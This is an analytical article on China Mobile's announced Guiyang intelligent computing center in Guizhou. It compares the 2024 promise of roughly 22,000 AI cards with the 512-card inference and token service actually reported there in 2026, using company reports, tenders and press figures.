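# China Mobile Guiyang Intelligent Computing Center in the Guizhou national hub

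## The April 2024 announcement and what it promised for Guiyang

In April 2024, the telecommunications company China Mobile announced the China Mobile Guiyang Intelligent Computing Center, an AI data center planned for Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in southwestern China. "Intelligent computing center" (智算中心) is the Chinese industry's name for a data center full of accelerator cards, circuit boards that each carry a chip built for AI calculations. China Mobile promised three such centers for 2024, with almost 60,000 cards in total. Two, in the northern cities of Hohhot and Harbin, opened that year.

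No record has been found of a center opening in Guiyang at close to the announced scale. China Mobile's 2024 sustainability report (中国移动, *2024 年可持续发展报告*) lists only Hohhot and Harbin as sites where the company had built centers of more than 10,000 cards. In July 2026, the company's Guizhou branch described 64 servers and 512 cards operating in its Guiyang data center (贵州移动, 2026). China Mobile may have built more there, which tender documents or the full annual reports could show.

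China Mobile is a state-owned carrier with more than a billion mobile customers. Its 2024 revenue was about 1.04 trillion yuan, according to 张 (2025), in *中国移动2024年营收破万亿元*. The company came to Guizhou long before the present demand for AI. *夯实“底座” 抢占智算制高点* (2024), an article in the Guiyang daily 贵阳日报, reports that all three big Chinese carriers broke ground in 2013 in Gui'an New Area, a development zone beside Guiyang. China Mobile's site there covers 18.3 hectares and represents an investment of 2 billion yuan, according to *China Mobile*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory.

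The site later became part of a national program, "East Data, West Computing", which moves data from the crowded east coast to inland regions with more spare energy. 贵阳日报 says the program began in 2021, while tech360.tv, a technology news site, says 2022. Guizhou is one of its eight national computing hubs. 贵阳日报 puts the network delay from Guiyang at 10 milliseconds to the Guangdong and Hong Kong area and 18 to the Beijing area. Delays this short hardly matter for a training run that lasts for weeks.

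### Cards, clusters and EFLOPS

A 10,000-card cluster joins at least that many cards by fast network links so that they can train one model together. *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”* (2026), a report in the newspaper 经济参考报 on the Hohhot center, identifies coordination as the difficulty. A single failed card or late transfer can ruin the whole training run. The managers at Hohhot report that their cluster keeps more than 90 percent of the speed-up that perfect coordination would give, so 20,000 cards do the work of at least 18,000 perfectly coordinated ones.

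This effort makes it possible to train very large models. In *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, China Mobile engineers 丁, 张 and colleagues (2024) conclude that a 10,000-card cluster of Chinese chips can support the training of models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The same cards split into small groups for different customers would have the same total capacity on paper but could not train such models.

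Companies state the size of these centers in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the theoretical maximum number of additions and multiplications the chips can perform each second. A single modern card reaches hundreds of TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. One PFLOPS, which Chinese reports often shorten to "P", is 10^15 operations per second. One EFLOPS is 10^18, or 1,000P.

In its report on the April announcement, the business news service Yicai gave Hohhot's computing power as 6.7 EFLOPS but wrongly explained this as 6.7 billion operations per second. The correct figure is 6.7 billion billion, or about 335 trillion operations per second for each of Hohhot's roughly 20,000 cards. Yicai's figure would give each card only 335,000 operations per second, about the rate at which an early home computer's processor carried out simple whole-number instructions.

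The number format can also make capacity figures misleading. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP32 in 32 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so the same chip has a higher FLOPS figure in FP16. Models can mostly be trained at the lower precision, so China Mobile states its AI capacity in FP16. It states the capacity of its ordinary servers in FP32.

China Mobile's figures for the end of 2024 show how much numerical precision affects reported computing power. Its sustainability report lists 29.2 EFLOPS (FP16) of self-built AI computing power, meaning capacity on equipment the company owns, and 8.5 EFLOPS (FP32) of general computing power, but gives a total of 17.3 EFLOPS (FP32). Subtracting the general part leaves 8.8 EFLOPS for AI, so China Mobile seems to have counted about 3.3 EFLOPS in FP16 as 1 EFLOPS in FP32. This rate is inferred from the arithmetic, because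 the report's footnote on the total does not give one. At that rate, Hohhot's 6.7 EFLOPS would be about 2 EFLOPS in FP32. Comparing one center's FP16 figure with a provincial or national total in FP32 therefore makes the center look about three times too large.

### What China Mobile said on 28 April 2024

The announcement came at the Computing Power Network Conference on Sunday, 28 April 2024. Most of it concerned the Hohhot center, which had just gone into operation, and it included very little about Guiyang. Yicai reported the next day that China Mobile planned to open centers in Harbin and Guiyang "this year", and that the three centers would together provide core computing power "equivalent to almost 60,000 AI accelerator cards". Yicai's report doesn't give a separate card count, an EFLOPS figure, a chip supplier or an opening month for Guiyang.

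A second account, *AI data training supported by domestic chips, supercomputers* (Ma and Yang, 2024), quotes Gao Tongqing, a deputy general manager of China Mobile, on three AI computing clusters that the company would bring into commercial use that year. They would house nearly 60,000 domestic AI chips in total, for training large language models in fields such as transportation, healthcare and finance. Gao does not name Guiyang in the reported remarks, but the number of sites, the year and the total number of chips all match the first account.

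The two versions promise slightly different things, though. If three buildings "house" the chips, the figure is a count of physical chips. Computing power "equivalent to" 60,000 cards could come from fewer, more powerful cards, converted into units of a standard card. The first reading is more natural, because China Mobile gave an ordinary count of about 20,000 cards for Hohhot at the same event.

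The United States had restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, and the share of Chinese chips in a new center was a selling point. At Hohhot that share was about 85 percent, which leaves up to 3,000 foreign cards among 20,000. Gao's "nearly 60,000 domestic chips" can still be roughly true if Harbin and Guiyang were to use only Chinese chips, as Harbin later did. Gao's remark is the only hint in either account about the chips planned for Guiyang, and Gao did not name the maker.

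Neither China Mobile's own text of the announcement nor a company statement with a separate figure for Guiyang has been found. The wording therefore comes from these press reports.

### The implied size of the announced center

Subtracting the other two centers' published card counts from the total of 60,000 leaves about 22,000 cards for Guiyang. Hohhot has about 20,000, and China Daily's *China's largest AI computing center to be launched in Harbin* (2024) gave 18,000 for Harbin shortly before that center's planned start on 30 August.

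The announced Guiyang center's computing power can be estimated from the rates per card at Hohhot and Harbin. Hohhot's 6.7 EFLOPS over 20,000 cards comes to 335 TFLOPS each. *深度调研|国产万卡集群筑牢“底座” 龙江算力“加速喷涌”* (孙, 2026) reports 6,930P from just over 18,000 cards at Harbin, or about 385 TFLOPS each. It does not give the number format, but FP16 is likely because China Mobile usually states AI capacity that way. At these rates, Guiyang's 22,000 cards would supply roughly 7.4 to 8.5 EFLOPS, which would have made it the largest of the three centers.

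This number is inferred from press figures, not supplied by China Mobile, and it changes if those figures change. 科技日报 (2024), the Science and Technology Daily, reported 19,000 cards at Hohhot in August 2024, and "almost 60,000" could easily mean 58,000.

| Assumed total | Hohhot | Harbin | Left for Guiyang | Implied EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 | 7.4 to 8.5 |
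| 60,000 | 19,000 | 18,000 | 23,000 | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| 58,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 6.7 to 7.7 |

Another, simpler possibility is that in April China Mobile had in mind three centers of nearly 20,000 cards each. The count for Harbin dates from four months later, so in that case the figure for Guiyang obtained by subtraction includes cards that the company had meant for Harbin.

The rate per card is even less certain, because it depends on which chips a center buys. China Mobile's Beijing center opened in June 2024 with nearly 4,000 cards and a little over 1,000 PFLOPS, according to *China Mobile launches Beijing computing power center* (Liu, 2024). That is about 250 TFLOPS per card, and at that rate 22,000 cards would provide only 5.5 EFLOPS. The card count is therefore a better measure of what was promised for Guiyang than the EFLOPS range, which is a rough estimate based on that count.

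On any of these readings, the announced center was to be about five times the size of Beijing's, with well over 10,000 cards. At eight cards per server, as in the equipment 贵州移动 describes, 22,000 cards would fill 2,750 servers.

### The "4+N+31+X" layout and the earlier Guizhou node

China Mobile sorts its data centers by a scheme that it writes as "4+N+31+X", and both the company and the press use the formula to convey a site's importance. A footnote in 中国移动's sustainability report defines the terms:

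- "4" stands for four regions of high demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao, and Chengdu-Chongqing.
- "N" stands for central nodes, which are the large data centers inside the ten data center clusters of the national hubs, plus the one in Harbin.
- "31" stands for the large data centers in the individual provinces.
- "X" stands for edge nodes, meaning city-level data centers and equipment rooms.

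Gui'an is one of the ten clusters, so China Mobile's site there is an "N". Local accounts tend to rank their own site higher than the footnote does. 孙 calls Harbin one of four core nodes, although the footnote lists Harbin under "N" and uses the "4" only for regions. 贵州移动 likewise calls the Guiyang data center the layout's western core (西部核心), a rank that does not appear in the footnote. The scheme classifies places, so a site has the same label whether it holds 500 cards or 20,000, and the label is not evidence that the announced Guiyang center exists.

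China Mobile has a companion plan for AI equipment, called "N+X". Zhang Pengfei of the company's planning and construction department told Yicai in April 2024 that 12 intelligent computing centers were already running across the country. A few weeks later Sun Shaoling, a deputy general manager of China Mobile's cloud division, included Guizhou when he listed the locations of the first 12, in a talk that 环球网's *大模型算力爬坡,中国移动打造新型智算能力体系* (2024) reports. So China Mobile already had some AI computing power in the province, presumably at the Gui'an site, when it spoke of the Guiyang center as still to open.

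Sun's figures also imply that this node must have been much smaller than the announced center. The 12 nodes together had 17 EFLOPS (FP16). If that total includes Hohhot's 6.7, the other 11 shared 10.3 EFLOPS and averaged a little under 1 EFLOPS each. A center of 22,000 cards would have taken up more than 70 percent of that 10.3, leaving less than 30 percent for the other ten nodes, including those of the Beijing and Shanghai regions. Heilongjiang was also on Sun's list months before the large Harbin cluster started up, so a province could have a modest node before its 10,000-card center.

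This makes some later mentions of Guiyang hard to interpret. 神州鲲泰, a Chinese server brand that supplies China Mobile, has an undated page about that work, which lists Guiyang and Hohhot as places where China Mobile builds intelligent computing centers. The page gives no size for Guiyang, so it could refer only to the early node.

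## What China Mobile opened and bought from 2024 to 2026

The Hohhot center was already running when China Mobile announced the three centers. The Harbin center officially began operating a little over four months later, in September 2024, according to China Mobile's *Annual Report 2024*. Guiyang's progress after April 2024 is much harder to trace.

### Hohhot and Harbin

The card counts and EFLOPS figures in the table come from China Mobile's *2025 Sustainability Report*. The share of Chinese chips at Hohhot is the company's April 2024 figure, from Yicai's *China Mobile Opens World's Biggest Super Computing Hub Run by Global Carrier*. The chip makers' names come from MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025), and the training run lengths come from 经济参考报 and 孙.

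| | Hohhot | Harbin |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Cards | nearly 20,000 | 18,000 |
| AI computing power (FP16) | 6.7 EFLOPS | 6.93 EFLOPS |
| Chinese chips | 85 percent | 100 percent |
| Chip maker named | Biren | Cambricon |
| Long training runs | 22 days without interruption | more than 25 days |

MLex does not give either maker's share of the cards. Hohhot certainly has other suppliers, because its operators describe a mixture of brands.

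China Mobile calls Hohhot the largest "single-unit liquid-cooled" center of any telecom operator in the world, and Harbin the largest "single-cluster" one. Hohhot has more cards, so Harbin's title makes sense only if Hohhot's cards are divided into more than one cluster. Their mix of brands would be a good reason to divide them. Guiyang's 22,000 cards could also have been divided, in which case the center might not have been able to use them all on one model.

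Zhao Lei, who heads the computing office of China Mobile's Heilongjiang branch, said the branch completed the Harbin cluster in "two 100 days" in 2024. On that schedule, a Guiyang center could have opened by the end of 2024 if work had begun by the middle of June. The Harbin site has 86 hectares of land and a power supply of more than 200 megawatts. The Guiyang site is much smaller, at 18.3 hectares, but 22,000 cards need only a few thousand servers, so the amount of land alone would not have ruled them out.

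### Running 10,000 cards as one machine

All the performance figures for the two centers come from the people who run them, and neither newspaper reports an outside test.

During training, each card works on part of a calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin. The more cards there are, the more time they can lose waiting. Tang Xuwen, who runs computing operations at the Inner Mongolia branch, told 经济参考报 that Hohhot's speed-up of more than 90 percent depends on fast links between the cards and on monitoring the whole chain of hardware and software. The figure measures only how well the cards work together. It doesn't mean a training run gets 90 percent of the theoretical 6.7 EFLOPS, because even a card working alone spends part of its time moving data in and out of memory.

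Hohhot has the added problem of using chips from different makers, each with its own drivers and programming tools. Software written for one brand will not run on another without changes, so China Mobile uses its Jiutian AI platform to assign work across the different systems. China Mobile also lists "heterogeneous mixed training" as a function of the platform, which means that different kinds of chips can train one model together. This is harder than managing them side by side, because the faster cards must wait for the slower ones unless the software divides the work unevenly. Harbin avoids part of this difficulty if its 18,000 Chinese cards are all of one type, but neither the company nor 孙 says whether they are.

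孙 reports 99.998 percent availability at Harbin over nearly two years, which allows only about 20 minutes of downtime. The average recovery takes up to 5 minutes, so there is room for about four outages of that length. Individual failures among 18,000 cards must be far more common, so the availability figure probably counts only failures that stop the whole service.

孙 also reports that a team of more than 60 specialists can locate a fault in 3 minutes and repair it in 15. 孙 does not explain why this differs from the 5-minute average, but the figures are consistent if "recovery" means restarting the work on spare cards and "repair" means dealing with the faulty part.

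The length of a training run is a better test of reliability than availability, since one run needs thousands of cards to keep working together for weeks. Hohhot's longest uninterrupted run lasted 22 days. If it used 10,000 cards, they worked for a combined 600 years or so without a fault that stopped the run. Either the hardware is remarkably reliable, or the software replaced failed cards and this was not counted as an interruption. 经济参考报 does not give the number of cards, so the run may have used only part of the center. 孙 describes 10,000-card training at Harbin that lasted more than 25 days but does not call it uninterrupted.

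Engineers usually protect long training runs with checkpoints, saved copies of the model's state from which training can restart. China Mobile says SOFT-CKPT and other techniques enabled stable training for more than 30 days on its cloud platform. It does not name a center or say how many cards the training used.

Much of the remaining effort goes into cooling and power. The Hohhot center cools its chips with liquid that flows through metal plates, and its operators report a PUE as low as 1.15. PUE is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so 1.0 is ideal. China Mobile's large data centers averaged 1.285 in 2025. Hohhot's managers say they can also shift work to match the supply of renewable power, running more training when solar power is plentiful and running less urgent jobs on windy nights.

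### Guiyang in the company's reports

In the 2024 annual report, Yang Jie, then chairman, wrote that two "mega-scale" centers of the 10,000-card class in Hohhot and Harbin had begun operating. Neither Yang's statement nor the business review mentions one in Guiyang.

China Mobile also reported that the first 13 nodes of its AI computing network were in operation, one more than in April. This count is weak evidence about Guiyang because Guizhou was already among the 12 nodes Sun Shaoling listed in spring 2024. A large new center there could have expanded the existing node without adding to the total.

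According to the English edition of China Mobile's *2024 Sustainability Report*, the company's own AI capacity rose by 19.1 EFLOPS in 2024 to 29.2, so it must have started the year at 10.1. Adding Hohhot's 6.7 gives 16.8, almost exactly the 17 EFLOPS that Sun reported a few weeks after Hohhot opened. This suggests that the company counted Hohhot as new capacity in 2024.

Hohhot and Harbin account for 13.6 of the 19.1 EFLOPS, and the Beijing center, which opened in June, adds about 1. That leaves roughly 4.5 EFLOPS for all other sites in the country. A Guiyang center of the implied size would have provided 7.4 EFLOPS or more at Hohhot's rate per card, and 5.5 even at Beijing's lower rate. So China Mobile almost certainly did not have a full-size Guiyang center of its own in operation by the end of 2024. A center with 10,000 cards, at 3.4 to 3.9 EFLOPS, would fit only if the company had added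 very little elsewhere.

The plan for 2025 was also modest. In March 2025, He Biao, then chief executive, said China Mobile would invest 37.3 billion yuan in computing power that year and bring its AI capacity to more than 34 EFLOPS, MLex reports. Reaching 34 EFLOPS would mean adding about 5 nationwide, less than Hohhot alone had added in 2024.

For the end of 2025, China Mobile instead reported a total of 92.5 EFLOPS (FP16), which includes rented capacity, according to a footnote in its *Annual Report 2025*. The company left the column for 2024 blank. MLex describes the 29.2 from a year earlier as excluding leased resources, so the two figures are not comparable. The company's reports don't divide the 92.5 into owned and rented parts. If its own capacity had only just reached the planned 34 EFLOPS, it would have been renting the other 58 or so, more than 60 percent of the total. The total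 could include cards in Guizhou that belong to another company, so it doesn't help find a center that China Mobile built.

China Mobile's 2025 annual report lists Guizhou among eight national hubs where the company "accelerated resource planning and construction", but this passage concerns data centers in general. In the business review, the company also says that its national and regional AI training nodes cover "basically all" eight hubs. It counts 2 national and 12 regional nodes, ranging from 100 cards to more than 10,000, but describes only Hohhot and Harbin individually. Guizhou may well have one of the 12 regional nodes, and the 512 cards that the Guizhou branch reported in 2026 would be enough for a smaller one.

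The most recent total, from China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), is 112.7 EFLOPS (FP16) in mid-2026, again including rented capacity and up 22 percent in six months on the same basis. More than 90 percent of the resources in service were in use, and half-year revenue from AI computing services had more than doubled to 5.3 billion yuan. A general lack of customers is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of a large Guiyang center in 2026, though demand may have looked different in 2024. The chairman's statement in the report does not mention Guiyang either.

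### Tenders and delivery sites

In 2025, China Mobile bought servers for more than 5 billion yuan, mainly from established vendors such as ZTE and H3C, according to Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025). A separate tender for AI equipment in 2025 and 2026 included a package for the "CANN ecosystem". CANN is the software layer for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, so the package in practice required Huawei's chips but let several server makers compete. MLex names three winners, Henan Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu and Wuhan Yangtze Computing, all Huawei partners. Delivery addresses could reveal a project before it opens, but neither account gives them. Some of this equipment could have gone to Guiyang.

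China Mobile's two large Ascend purchases of 2026 were for its Hohhot data center, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026), which mentions no lot for Guiyang. China Mobile selected suppliers for 6,208 cards in April, for 2.06 billion yuan, and for another 3,840 in August, for about 1.29 billion yuan before tax, bringing the total to 10,048 cards and 3.35 billion yuan. The cards are for "supernodes", systems that link many cards so closely that they can work almost like one very large server. The August round combined an expansion of the Hohhot center with a supplementary purchase of supernodes.

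| Supplier in the August round | Lot | Cards | Million yuan | Yuan per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan Yangtze Computing | 1 | 1,920 | 621 | 323,000 |
| PowerLeader (宝德) | 1 | 768 | 248 | 323,000 |
| Henan Kunlun | 2 | 768 | 283 | 368,000 |
| Huakun Zhenyu | 2 | 384 | 142 | 370,000 |

The prices per card are calculated from 快科技's rounded totals and include each card's share of the servers and other equipment. Bids within each lot were almost identical, but the second lot cost about 14 percent more per card, and 快科技 does not explain why.

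Cards cost an average of about 333,000 yuan across both rounds. At that price, 22,000 cards for Guiyang would cost around 7.3 billion yuan, about a fifth of the company's computing budget for 2025. This estimate is rough because supernodes bought in 2026 may cost much more per card than ordinary AI servers did in 2024. Still, a purchase of several billion yuan should appear somewhere in the tender notices from 2024 or 2025.

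The new equipment would bring Hohhot to about 30,000 cards. In October 2026, 经济参考报 still reported around 20,000, probably without counting the additions. China Mobile is also expanding in Harbin, where the branch needed only two months in 2026 to finish the supporting facilities for a supernode project, Zhao told 孙. Two more buildings were nearly ready, and the branch planned five new ones for 2026 to 2030.

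According to the undated page from the server brand 神州鲲泰, its liquid-cooled cabinets for China Mobile also use Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors. The page names Hohhot, Wuhan and Harbin only as examples from 13 centers already in use, so the omission of Guiyang is weak evidence that it isn't one of them.

### Later plans for very large clusters

In 2025, China Mobile announced a much larger goal: a cluster of 100,000 cards with more than 100 EFLOPS by 2028, using only Chinese chips. That works out to at least 1,000 TFLOPS per card, about three times the rate at Hohhot. MLex describes the computing power as "nationwide" and does not name a site, so the cards could be spread over several centers, which may or may not include Guiyang.

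Chen Yangfan, the company's general manager, said at a computing conference on 12 September 2026 that China Mobile would speed up the building of inference clusters, which run finished models for users, according to 钛媒体's *中国移动总经理陈扬帆：适度超前建强算力基础设施，AIDC总签约规模超7GW* (2026). Chen also spoke of 布局多个万卡智算中心, which means laying out or deploying "several 10,000-card intelligent computing centers". 布局 can refer to plans as well as to finished work, and Chen named no locations. China Daily's English account of the conference, *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), omits the phrase and concentrates on data parks with gigawatt-scale power supplies. Both accounts put the company's contracts for AI data centers at more than 7 gigawatts, without listing sites.

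Chen paired the 10,000-card centers with a "distributed inference network". Requests from many users can run separately on small groups of cards, so a site can contribute to such a network without a cluster large enough to train the biggest models.

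## What China Mobile runs in Guiyang in 2026

China Mobile's Guiyang data center already does inference work of this kind on a small scale. Two published figures for its computing power in 2026 differ by a factor of almost five.

The larger figure comes from a promotional press release of 1 April 2026, PR Newswire's *This super server room in Gui'an can "breathe"!* (2026), which puts the whole data center's "total computing power" at "about 700P". The release compares this with all 1.4 billion people in China doing one addition per second for 16 years, or about 7 × 10^17 additions, which 700 PFLOPS can do in one second. It gives no card count, but it quotes a guide at the "China Mobile (Guiyang) Intelligent Computing Center", so an operating center with roughly the announced name exists.

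The smaller figure dates from 1 July, when Zhou Angguo, an engineer at the Guizhou branch's intelligent computing center, told 贵州移动 that self-built computing power had reached 143 PFLOPS. The 64 servers and 512 cards provide this capacity. Zhou said the branch also manages third-party computing resources, and that total storage is about 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes).

On 27 August, 梁 (2026) gave the same numbers in *聚焦2026数博会｜贵州：构建“算力-词元-应用”协同生态* and described the deployment of self-built resources as completed (已完成). That suggests no large batch of cards was still to come, unless "completed" refers to one phase of a longer project. Zhou is the named source in both articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

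### Reconciling 700P with 143 PFLOPS

Neither source mentions the other's figure or explains the difference. The most likely explanation is that the 700P includes equipment owned by other institutions. According to PR Newswire, 30 institutions, including Huawei and Alibaba, have moved into the data center. Their equipment could account for the 557P difference, which is about 80 percent of the 700P.

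Such equipment could be there under either of two arrangements. With hosting, the customer owns and runs the servers, and China Mobile supplies the building, power and cooling. With managed capacity (纳管), China Mobile's platform assigns work to servers that another company owns and that might be at another site. The branch does not say how much capacity it manages this way.

A different number format cannot by itself explain the gap between 143P and 700P. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on encrypted computing, lists 295 TFLOPS in FP16 for one version of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, and exactly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit integers. Counting 8-bit operations would therefore raise 143P to only about 286P.

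If the 700P figure is in FP32, which China Mobile uses when it adds AI cards and ordinary servers together, the gap is wider than it looks. *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives the 910B 73.7 TFLOPS in FP32, so 700P could mean about 9,500 such cards, or more of a chip with a lower FP32 rate. That count assumes ordinary servers contribute nothing, which is unrealistic for a site that also sells general computing. If the figure is in FP16, 700P is about 2,500 cards at the rate of the branch's own cards. In either case, the cards could belong to many owners and need not form one cluster.

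The 700P figure may also be older than the release. The release gives a forecast of about 150 EFLOPS for Guizhou's total "by the end of this year", but 梁 reports 176 EFLOPS by the end of July 2026. Either growth was much faster than expected, or the release contains text reused from 2025.

### The chip clue

Dividing 143 PFLOPS by 512 cards gives about 279 TFLOPS per card. The branch rounds to whole PFLOPS, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 278.3 to 280.3 TFLOPS.

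Huawei has published a rate in this range for older equipment. Its *Atlas 800 Training Server* (2021) lists a server with eight Ascend 910 chips in versions of 2.56, 2.24 and 2 PFLOPS (FP16). The 2.24 PFLOPS version has 280 TFLOPS per chip, and 64 of these servers would reach 143.4 PFLOPS. Huawei's product brochure *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021) also lists 280 TFLOPS for a single Atlas 300T training card.

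The newer Atlas 800I A2 would suit a site that runs trained models. Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide 08* (2025) lists telecom carriers among the server's intended users, but the guide's overview gives no FLOPS figure. Huawei has also not published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports 376 TFLOPS for a 24-core version of the chip, and *Ascend to Science* reports 294.9 TFLOPS for a 20-core version. A version about 5 percent slower than the 20-core one would fit Guiyang as well as the old Ascend 910 does.

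The latest equipment is a poor match. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page lists 3.4 PFLOPS (FP16) for the eight chips in an Atlas 650E, or 425 TFLOPS per chip.

| Chip or server | TFLOPS per chip (FP16) | PFLOPS for 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, slowest Atlas 800 version | 250 | 128 |
| Ascend 910, middle Atlas 800 version | 280 | 143 |
| Ascend 910B, 20 cores | 295 | 151 |
| Ascend 910, fastest Atlas 800 version | 320 | 164 |
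| Ascend 910B, 24 cores | 376 | 193 |
| Atlas 650E | 425 | 218 |

The match makes Ascend chips a good guess for Guiyang, but it doesn't prove that the center uses them. Li and colleagues note that another Chinese card, apparently Muxi's C500, has the same official figure of 280 TFLOPS.

The server brand 神州鲲泰 supplied more than 400 servers with Huawei processors for China Mobile's Jiutian language model. The 64 servers could be among them, but the brand does not say where its servers went.

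### How the token factory works

The Guizhou branch calls its main AI service a "token factory" (词元工厂). A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Customers send text to a model and pay for the tokens, so they don't need AI servers of their own. Zhou described four steps to 贵州移动:

1. The branch combines its AI servers, storage, network and security equipment into one pool.
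2. A cloud management platform monitors the pool, raises alarms and assigns work to the equipment.
3. A separate AI service platform runs the models, controls each customer's access and meters the use.
4. The branch packages all this as a service that customers reach through an API, a standard connection between their software and the model.

The branch has installed several Chinese open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, on its platform. It also offers closed models such as ByteDance's Doubao, but says only that it has connected them. Requests for the closed models may well run on their owners' servers, in which case the 512 cards don't handle all of the token factory's volume.

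Routing software sends simple tasks, such as summaries and classification, to smaller models and reserves stronger ones for difficult reasoning and long texts. This can save a lot of computation, because a language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore does almost nine times as much work per token as one with 8 billion. The platform also stores some results for reuse and limits how many requests run at once.

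Customers can pay per token, per call or through prepaid token packages. Zhou told Liang that most of the demand comes from companies. The branch also rents out whole servers on which customers install their own models. These servers are presumably unavailable for the token service during the rental.

#### Ten billion tokens a day

Daily volume passed 10 billion tokens in early May 2026 and has stayed around that level, two to three times the volume at the start of the year. Zhou estimates that an ordinary user consumes about 2 million tokens a month, so one day's volume would last that user more than 400 years. 张 (2026), in *贵州：塑造词元经济时代的AI生产能力*, reports nearly 175 trillion tokens a day across China in June, about 17,500 times the Guiyang volume.

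The reported volume is plausible for 512 cards. Ten billion tokens a day is about 116,000 per second, or 226 per card. Even if every token came from a model with 70 billion parameters, the arithmetic would take about 16 PFLOPS, 11 percent of the cards' theoretical maximum. The cards may still be busy more than 11 percent of the time, because memory speed often limits inference before arithmetic does.

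Token counts from Guizhou's sellers need some caution. Three articles published within a week gave very different token volumes for 数据宝, a local data company. 梁 reports a peak output of 300 million tokens an hour, which would be at most 7.2 billion a day. 贵州日报 (2026), in *贵州从“算力枢纽”迈向“词元高地”*, puts the daily volume in the tens of billions, and 张 puts it in the hundreds of billions. The first figure may leave out the text customers send in, but that wouldn't explain the tenfold difference between the other two. Zhou does not say whether the Guizhou branch counts input, output or both.

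#### The cost claim

The branch says its overall cost per token is more than 20 percent below that of "industry platforms", and credits the routing and caching, plus Guizhou's cool climate. It does not name the platforms or publish prices.

Cooling can explain only a small part of the 20 percent. If the site's PUE is 1.196, as the April release seems to say, the same computing equipment would need about 7 percent less electricity in total than at 1.285, the 2025 average for China Mobile's large data centers. Li and colleagues put electricity at a third to a half of computing costs, so the saving would be around 2 to 3.5 percent. Cheap local power could add to that, but most of the 20 percent would have to come from how the platform uses its cards and models. Some of it may come from giving customers a smaller model than a competitor would use.

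### What a center of this size can do

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that pretraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or more requires a 10,000-card cluster with EFLOPS-scale computing power. In pretraining, a large model first learns from an enormous body of text. CAICT considers a center in the 100-PFLOPS class enough for inference, and for training or fine-tuning models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular industry or task with much less data.

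Guiyang's 143 PFLOPS puts it in the smaller class. The difference matters for training large models such as China Mobile's own Jiutian, which CAICT reports has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens with a 10,000-card cluster. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so if every token used the whole model, the total was about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. CAICT considers 40 to 50 percent of a cluster's theoretical maximum good performance during training. At 40 percent, Guiyang's 512 cards would need about ten years to train Jiutian, and Harbin's 6.93 EFLOPS would need about 75 days. A single cluster with 700P in FP16 would need two years.

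By the same arithmetic, however, the 512 cards could fine-tune a model of 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens in about three hours.

Inference also divides easily among servers. MindIE-LLM, Huawei's software for running language models, lists a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters as suitable for eight cards in an Atlas 800I A2. If Guiyang's 64 servers are comparable, each could run its own copy, and a fault in one would not interrupt the others. The full DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters and takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least three servers if each card has 32 gigabytes of memory, as in the old Atlas 800, or two if each has 64 gigabytes.

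This is why CAICT stresses memory and fast data transfer more than raw arithmetic for inference. The FLOPS figure alone is also a poor measure of the token service's quality. Customers care more about how many tokens the system produces per second and how long they wait for an answer, and the branch has published neither figure.

A pool of several hundred cards is not unusual for a provincial branch. CAICT describes a pool of 1,024 cards from the chip maker Iluvatar at China Mobile's Shandong branch, twice as many as in Guiyang, as an example of a center dedicated to inference. It names only Hohhot and Harbin as China Mobile's 10,000-card centers, but that passage closely follows the company's own account, so it adds little independent evidence.

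### The Xinghe building

The April release describes the site's Xinghe Data Center as China's largest data center in a single converted warehouse. It has over 3,000 cabinets and room for more than 30,000 AI, general computing and storage servers.

Those 30,000 places are a poor guide to the number of AI cards. They may be empty, and about ten to a cabinet suits ordinary servers without accelerator cards. If every place held an eight-card AI server, the building would have 240,000 cards, four times as many as China Mobile promised for Hohhot, Harbin and Guiyang together.

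AI servers are also bigger and use more power. The older Atlas 800 draws up to 5.6 kilowatts, according to Huawei, and the newer Atlas 650E about 14.5. At one server per cabinet, the 64 operating servers would occupy about 2 percent of the building, and the announced center's roughly 2,750 servers would fill most of it. If those were Atlas 800s, they would draw up to 15.4 megawatts, not counting cooling. The release does not specify how much power each cabinet can supply or how many cabinets are in use.

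Air-conditioning units outside the building remove the heat. A cooling tower adds a curtain of water, which absorbs heat as it evaporates. Magnets suspend each compressor's moving core so that it turns without friction, which saves energy and reduces wear. Below 14°C, the system can switch to outside cooling and stop the compressors. According to PR Newswire, this is possible for nearly half the year and saves as much electricity as 15,000 households use in a year.

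The release gives an "energy efficiency ratio" of 1.196, which is almost certainly the PUE. This is just under the limit of 1.2 in Guizhou's current five-year plan, as reported in *何以中国·青绿人间丨喀斯特群山筑算力高地* (央广网, 2026). The release does not say whether 1.196 is a yearly average, a design value or the best result in cool weather, when the compressors are off.

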